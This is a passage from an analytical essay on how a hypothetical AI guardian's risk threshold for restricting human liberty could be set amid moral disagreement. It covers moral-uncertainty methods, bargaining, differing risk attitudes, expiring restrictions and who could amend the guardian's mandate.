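Some methods also reward exaggeration. If the group that wants 8.9% asked for 100% instead, the mean would rise to 27%, while the median would stay at 3.75%. With the geometric mean, a single person who followed maximin and asked for a threshold of zero would make the threshold zero for everyone. Neither request would move the median much, but the median doesn't reflect how strongly people feel or how much they think is at stake. If 51% of people wanted a threshold of 5%, the median would be 5% whatever the other 49% wanted. None of the four methods can include people who think no probability justifies restricting the innocent, unless someone makes up a threshold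 for them.

### Treating the disagreement as moral uncertainty

Philosophers have studied the similar problem of how one person should act when unsure which moral theory is true. A guardian could use these philosophers' methods if its designers weighted each theory, either by their own confidence in it or by how many people accept it.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, describe the most popular method, maximising expected choiceworthiness. An act's choiceworthiness on a given theory is the strength of that theory's reasons for doing it. For each act, the method multiplies each theory's strength of reasons by the theory's weight and adds up the results. It then picks the act with the highest total.

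The calculation is possible only if the theories share a scale. Suppose the choice is between the total view, with 1,000 later centuries at stake, and a view on which only this century counts. If a free century is worth the same on both views, catastrophe is about a thousand times worse on the total view. If catastrophe is instead equally bad on both, a century of lost liberty matters a thousand times less on the total view. Each theory's own threshold is the same on either scale, but the combined threshold is very different:

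| Weight on the total view | A free century counts equally | Catastrophe counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.45% | 4.95% |
| 10% | 0.05% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 0.01% | 2.5% |

Neither theory determines which column to use. Using centuries as the unit, which seems natural, leads to the other main objection, which philosophers call fanaticism. If humanity could last a billion years, a 1% weight on the total view would lower the combined threshold to about one in two million. A theory that hardly anyone believed could then determine the guardian's threshold because it put more at stake.

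The guardian could avoid both problems by following only the theory with the most weight. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt object that it would then ignore a theory with 49% of the weight, even if the stakes were enormous under that theory and small under the leading one. The result would also depend on how the designers counted theories. If the total view had 40% of the weight and two rivals had 30% each, the guardian would follow the total view, but not if the designers split that view into two versions with 20% each.

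Bostrom and others have suggested a moral parliament, in which delegates representing different moral theories debate, make deals and reach a decision (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt 2024). Delegates of the total view could accept a ban on everyday surveillance, which matters little to them, in return for a low threshold for engineered diseases. The idea is attractive because a small group could win on the issues it cares about most without controlling everything. But nobody has specified the rules well enough to predict what the parliament would decide. If the delegates voted on each restriction without making deals, three of the four groups in the previous example would vote against it at a 2% risk, and the outcome would be the same as with the median.

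Dividing resources in proportion to the weights is simpler still. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, find this appealing for a donor torn between paying for deworming pills abroad and soup kitchens at home. But they show that it can be wasteful. A donor who gave half to a fertility charity and half to a contraception charity might achieve nothing, even though spending the money on malaria nets would have been better according to both of the theories behind those gifts. Proportional division also gives no guidance when a choice is all or nothing. For example, a guardian that closed half the world's private laboratories would take away half the freedom, and a plotter could still use the laboratories that stayed open.

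Kaczmarek and colleagues therefore prefer bargaining, which treats the theories like people negotiating an agreement that would benefit them all. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt study a version that uses the Nash bargaining solution. For each option, it measures how much each theory gains compared with what happens if the talks fail, raises each gain to the power of the theory's weight, and multiplies the results. It then picks the option with the largest product. This method needs no shared scale, because doubling all the values one theory assigns multiplies every option's product by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged.

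At a 2% risk, the total view favors restricting everyone and the single-century view favors leaving everyone free. The guardian could do either, or hold a lottery in which it restricts everyone with probability q. If each view would get its worst result should talks fail, the total view's gain from a deal is proportional to q and the single-century view's gain is proportional to 1 − q. With equal weights, the product q × (1 − q) is largest when q is one half, so the guardian should toss a coin. With weights of 90% and 10%, it should hold a lottery with those odds. The size of the stakes doesn't affect the odds, even though the total view would gain about 20 centuries of life from the restriction and the single-century view would lose only 0.03 of a century.

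The main objection is that nobody knows what outcome should apply if the talks fail. Moral theories don't really negotiate, so no fact settles what would happen without a deal. If the default were to leave people free, a representative of the single-century view could veto the restriction, because any chance of it would be worse by that view's standards. If the default were to restrict people, a representative of the total view could veto freedom. The designers would again have to decide which side needed the other's consent.

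Bargaining works better when there is a good compromise. Suppose each theory scores its favourite option at 1, the other theory's favourite at 0 and a licensing scheme for DNA synthesis at 0.7, and both get 0 if talks fail. Bargaining then selects the licensing scheme if each theory has at least 30% of the weight. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt still tentatively conclude that at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness is better than bargaining. They also admit that both methods assume each theory handles risk by averaging, so neither can accommodate maximin. This assumption also excludes a theory that squares probabilities.

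### Combining different attitudes to risk

People who agree about the value of every outcome may still want different thresholds because some are more cautious than others. The philosopher Simon Blessenohl showed in 2020 that this creates a dilemma for anyone who decides for a group. *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each* (2022) summarises the dilemma as sometimes having to choose either an option that everyone likes less or one that is sure to turn out worse.

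An example with two people shows how this can happen. Ann squares probabilities and Bob is neutral about risk. A guardian has to choose between two safety plans, and everyone agrees that there is a 50% chance that a threat is real. The table shows how well off each person would be:

| | Threat is real | Threat is not real |
|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | Ann 4, Bob 0 | Ann 4, Bob 10 |
| Plan 2 | Ann 0.1, Bob 4.1 | Ann 10.1, Bob 4.1 |

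Ann prefers Plan 1 because it guarantees her 4, while the gamble in Plan 2 is worth only 2.6 by her formula. Bob also prefers Plan 1, which gives him 5 on average instead of 4.1. Yet Plan 2 is certain to turn out better for the group. If the threat is real, one person gets 4.1 and the other 0.1, instead of 4 and 0 under Plan 1. If it is not, they get 10.1 and 4.1 instead of 10 and 4. The guardian therefore can't choose the plan with the better results without overriding what both people want.

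The dilemma doesn't arise in the standard case, where everyone shares the same fate. It could arise whenever a guardian's measures expose some people to more risk than others, for example if it had to decide which regions to protect first.

The philosopher Pietro Cibinel looks for a solution in *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each*, which bases the decision on the complaints that individuals could make. His later paper *Welfare and autonomy under risk* (2024) shows that respecting risk attitudes can conflict with judging results only by welfare. It compares a medicine that will fully cure one of two patients, with equal chances for each, and one that will half-cure both. Respecting the patients' wishes means using the first medicine if both love risk and the second if both hate it. The possible results are equally good for the patients' health in both cases, so a decision-maker who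 judged only by welfare would have to overrule one of these pairs. *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk* (2021) reports a related conflict, in which no method of evaluation can be rational, respect individual preferences and also ignore people's risk attitudes when no risk is involved.

### Whose caution should the guardian adopt?

Thoma asks whom an artificial agent acts for when it takes risks. She imagines an automated rescue centre that must send its only team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three and a 50% chance of saving nobody. Many human coordinators would choose the certain rescue, and Thoma sees nothing irrational or immoral in that. If the centre acts for an individual coordinator, its designers should therefore allow it to be cautious.

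A regulator would see the problem differently, because one decision about the software applies to many accidents. Over 100 independent cases, the cautious policy saves 100 people, while the risky one saves 150 on average and has less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. Thoma concludes that an agent acting for regulators should be neutral about risk.

Thoma's argument for risk neutrality relies on many independent choices, so it doesn't carry over to a guardian protecting humanity from extinction, which can happen only once, even though the guardian acts for everyone. The guardian also can't adopt each person's own risk attitude, as a self-driving car could. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) considers whether AI agents should copy their users' risk attitudes or use attitudes that developers set or constrain. A guardian with 8 billion users would have to combine their attitudes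 before it could copy them.

Buchak thinks people should be very cautious by default when they choose for others. According to *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Buchak suggests that giving a 50% chance of an improvement a weight of one-sixth is close to the limit of reasonable caution. If a guardian raised probabilities to the power that gives this weight, its threshold in the standard case would be just under 2%. It would restrict everyone at a 2% risk, although most people might be much less cautious. Mogensen adds that respect for risk attitudes makes little sense when a choice affects who will exist. We cannot ask how good a gamble is for someone who will never be born if it goes badly, so respecting risk attitudes gives the guardian no reason to be cautious about extinction on behalf of future people.

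In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), Thoma questions whether neutrality about values protects attitudes to risk. If people dislike risk for its own sake, overriding their caution is like overriding any other value they hold. But caution might be only a habit in how they pursue their goals, like always taking the left-hand one of two identical lettuces, and a government that ignored such a habit would wrong nobody. She also reports a proposal to accept public risks if a person with the population's average attitude would accept them. Suppose half of the population is risk-neutral and half squares probabilities. A person halfway between them, who raised probabilities to the power of 1.5, would have a threshold of 3.4%, while the average of the two groups' thresholds is about 3.8%. The choice of method matters much less here than it did with the total view.

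### Making a wrong threshold less costly

People may find it easier to accept a threshold they disagree with if they can limit the damage it does. The mandate could make every restriction expire after ten years unless people renew it. This would reassure people who fear permanent control, if renewal is a real decision. In 2001 the US Congress put expiry dates on 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act, and by 2006 it had made 14 of them permanent.

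The rule for renewal also favours one side. A two-thirds requirement lets just over a third of voters end a restriction if it applies to renewal, or keep the restriction if it applies to repeal. If the restriction expires on a fixed date, plotters could wait for it to lapse.

Reversible restrictions can reduce disagreement much more if people use the time to learn. Suppose a ten-year pause would remove all the danger while it lasted, and that research during the pause would show for certain whether the threat was real. If it was, the restriction would continue for the rest of the century, and otherwise it would end. For someone who values a restricted century at 0.95, the pause costs 0.005, and there is a probability p of losing another 0.045 later. Leaving people free costs p on average. The two are equal when p is about 0.5%, a tenth of the original threshold:

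| Value of a restricted century | Threshold for the whole century | Threshold for a ten-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 2.4% |

At a 10% risk, these two people would disagree about restricting everyone for a century, but both would accept the pause. At 2%, both would reject the century-long restriction but disagree about the pause. The pause looks less reversible to people who would spend the rest of their lives in it, or who would die before a forbidden treatment became available. If the research never produced a clear answer, the pause could last the whole century.

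Separate thresholds for each restriction would let people agree on mild measures while they argue about harsh ones. If one person valued a century of licensed DNA synthesis at 0.999 and another at 0.996, their thresholds for a fully effective scheme would be 0.1% and 0.4%, so both would support it at a 2% risk. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* suggests a similar division of the guardian itself, with different systems for biological threats, unsafe AI and diplomacy. This would stop a badly chosen threshold for one danger from affecting the others. But separate thresholds favour whoever defines the measures. If the guardian could impose any measure that reduced value by 0.001 whenever the risk passed 0.1%, it could impose 50 of them, which together would reduce value as much as the restriction in the standard case. The mandate would therefore also need to limit the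 total loss of value.

### Who could change the mandate?

The night-watchman proposal would let a consensus of the world's major powers amend the system's duties or retire it. Doing either would be deliberately difficult, but the rules wouldn't name the United States or China, since that would lock in today's balance of power. A treaty that still gave the Vatican great influence because it was once powerful would be a similar mistake.

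Requiring consensus among the major powers favours whatever threshold the guardian starts with. A single major power that accepts the total view could keep a starting threshold of 0.005%, however many others want 5%, and one that fears tyranny could keep a starting threshold of 8.9%. Countries that are not major powers have no say, and neither do future generations. The author's own comparison with an imagined treaty of 1700, in which the great powers gave away the galaxy, counts against this procedure, because today's major powers have no better claim to speak for people who will live in 2300.

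For cases the rules don't clearly cover, the author suggests that the system might predict what a chosen panel would agree, or work out a fair bargain between the world powers in proportion to how much power they have. If three powers held 50%, 30% and 20% of the world's power and wanted thresholds of 8.9%, 5% and 0.005% respectively, a bargain that settled on their weighted average would set the threshold at about 6%, compared with 4.6% if they counted equally. Such a bargain has a practical advantage, because a strong country might refuse to join, or try to stop the project, if it expected to do better alone. This is a reason to expect the arrangement to keep the peace, but it doesn't make the result fair to weaker powers.

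The author accepts that the powers might trade away other people's safety. To win China's support, the mandate might have to allow an invasion of Taiwan, which the author would consider sad but perhaps necessary. The author is also encouraged that the framers of the US Constitution managed to compromise over the slave trade. They barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and the enslaved people had no part in the negotiations.

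One commenter pointed out that the terms of any later agreement would depend on what happens if countries fail to agree. Today, they can go to war as a last resort. If the guardian prevents war, disputes must be settled some other way, such as by existing property rights, which would favour countries that already own a lot.

Making the mandate easier to amend would weaken these vetoes but create other dangers. A majority frightened by a recent attack could lower the threshold to almost zero, and a government that planned an attack could campaign to raise it. The mandate could require wider agreement to lower the threshold than to raise it. People who fear permanent control more than extinction would favor this rule, but those who fear extinction more would want it reversed.
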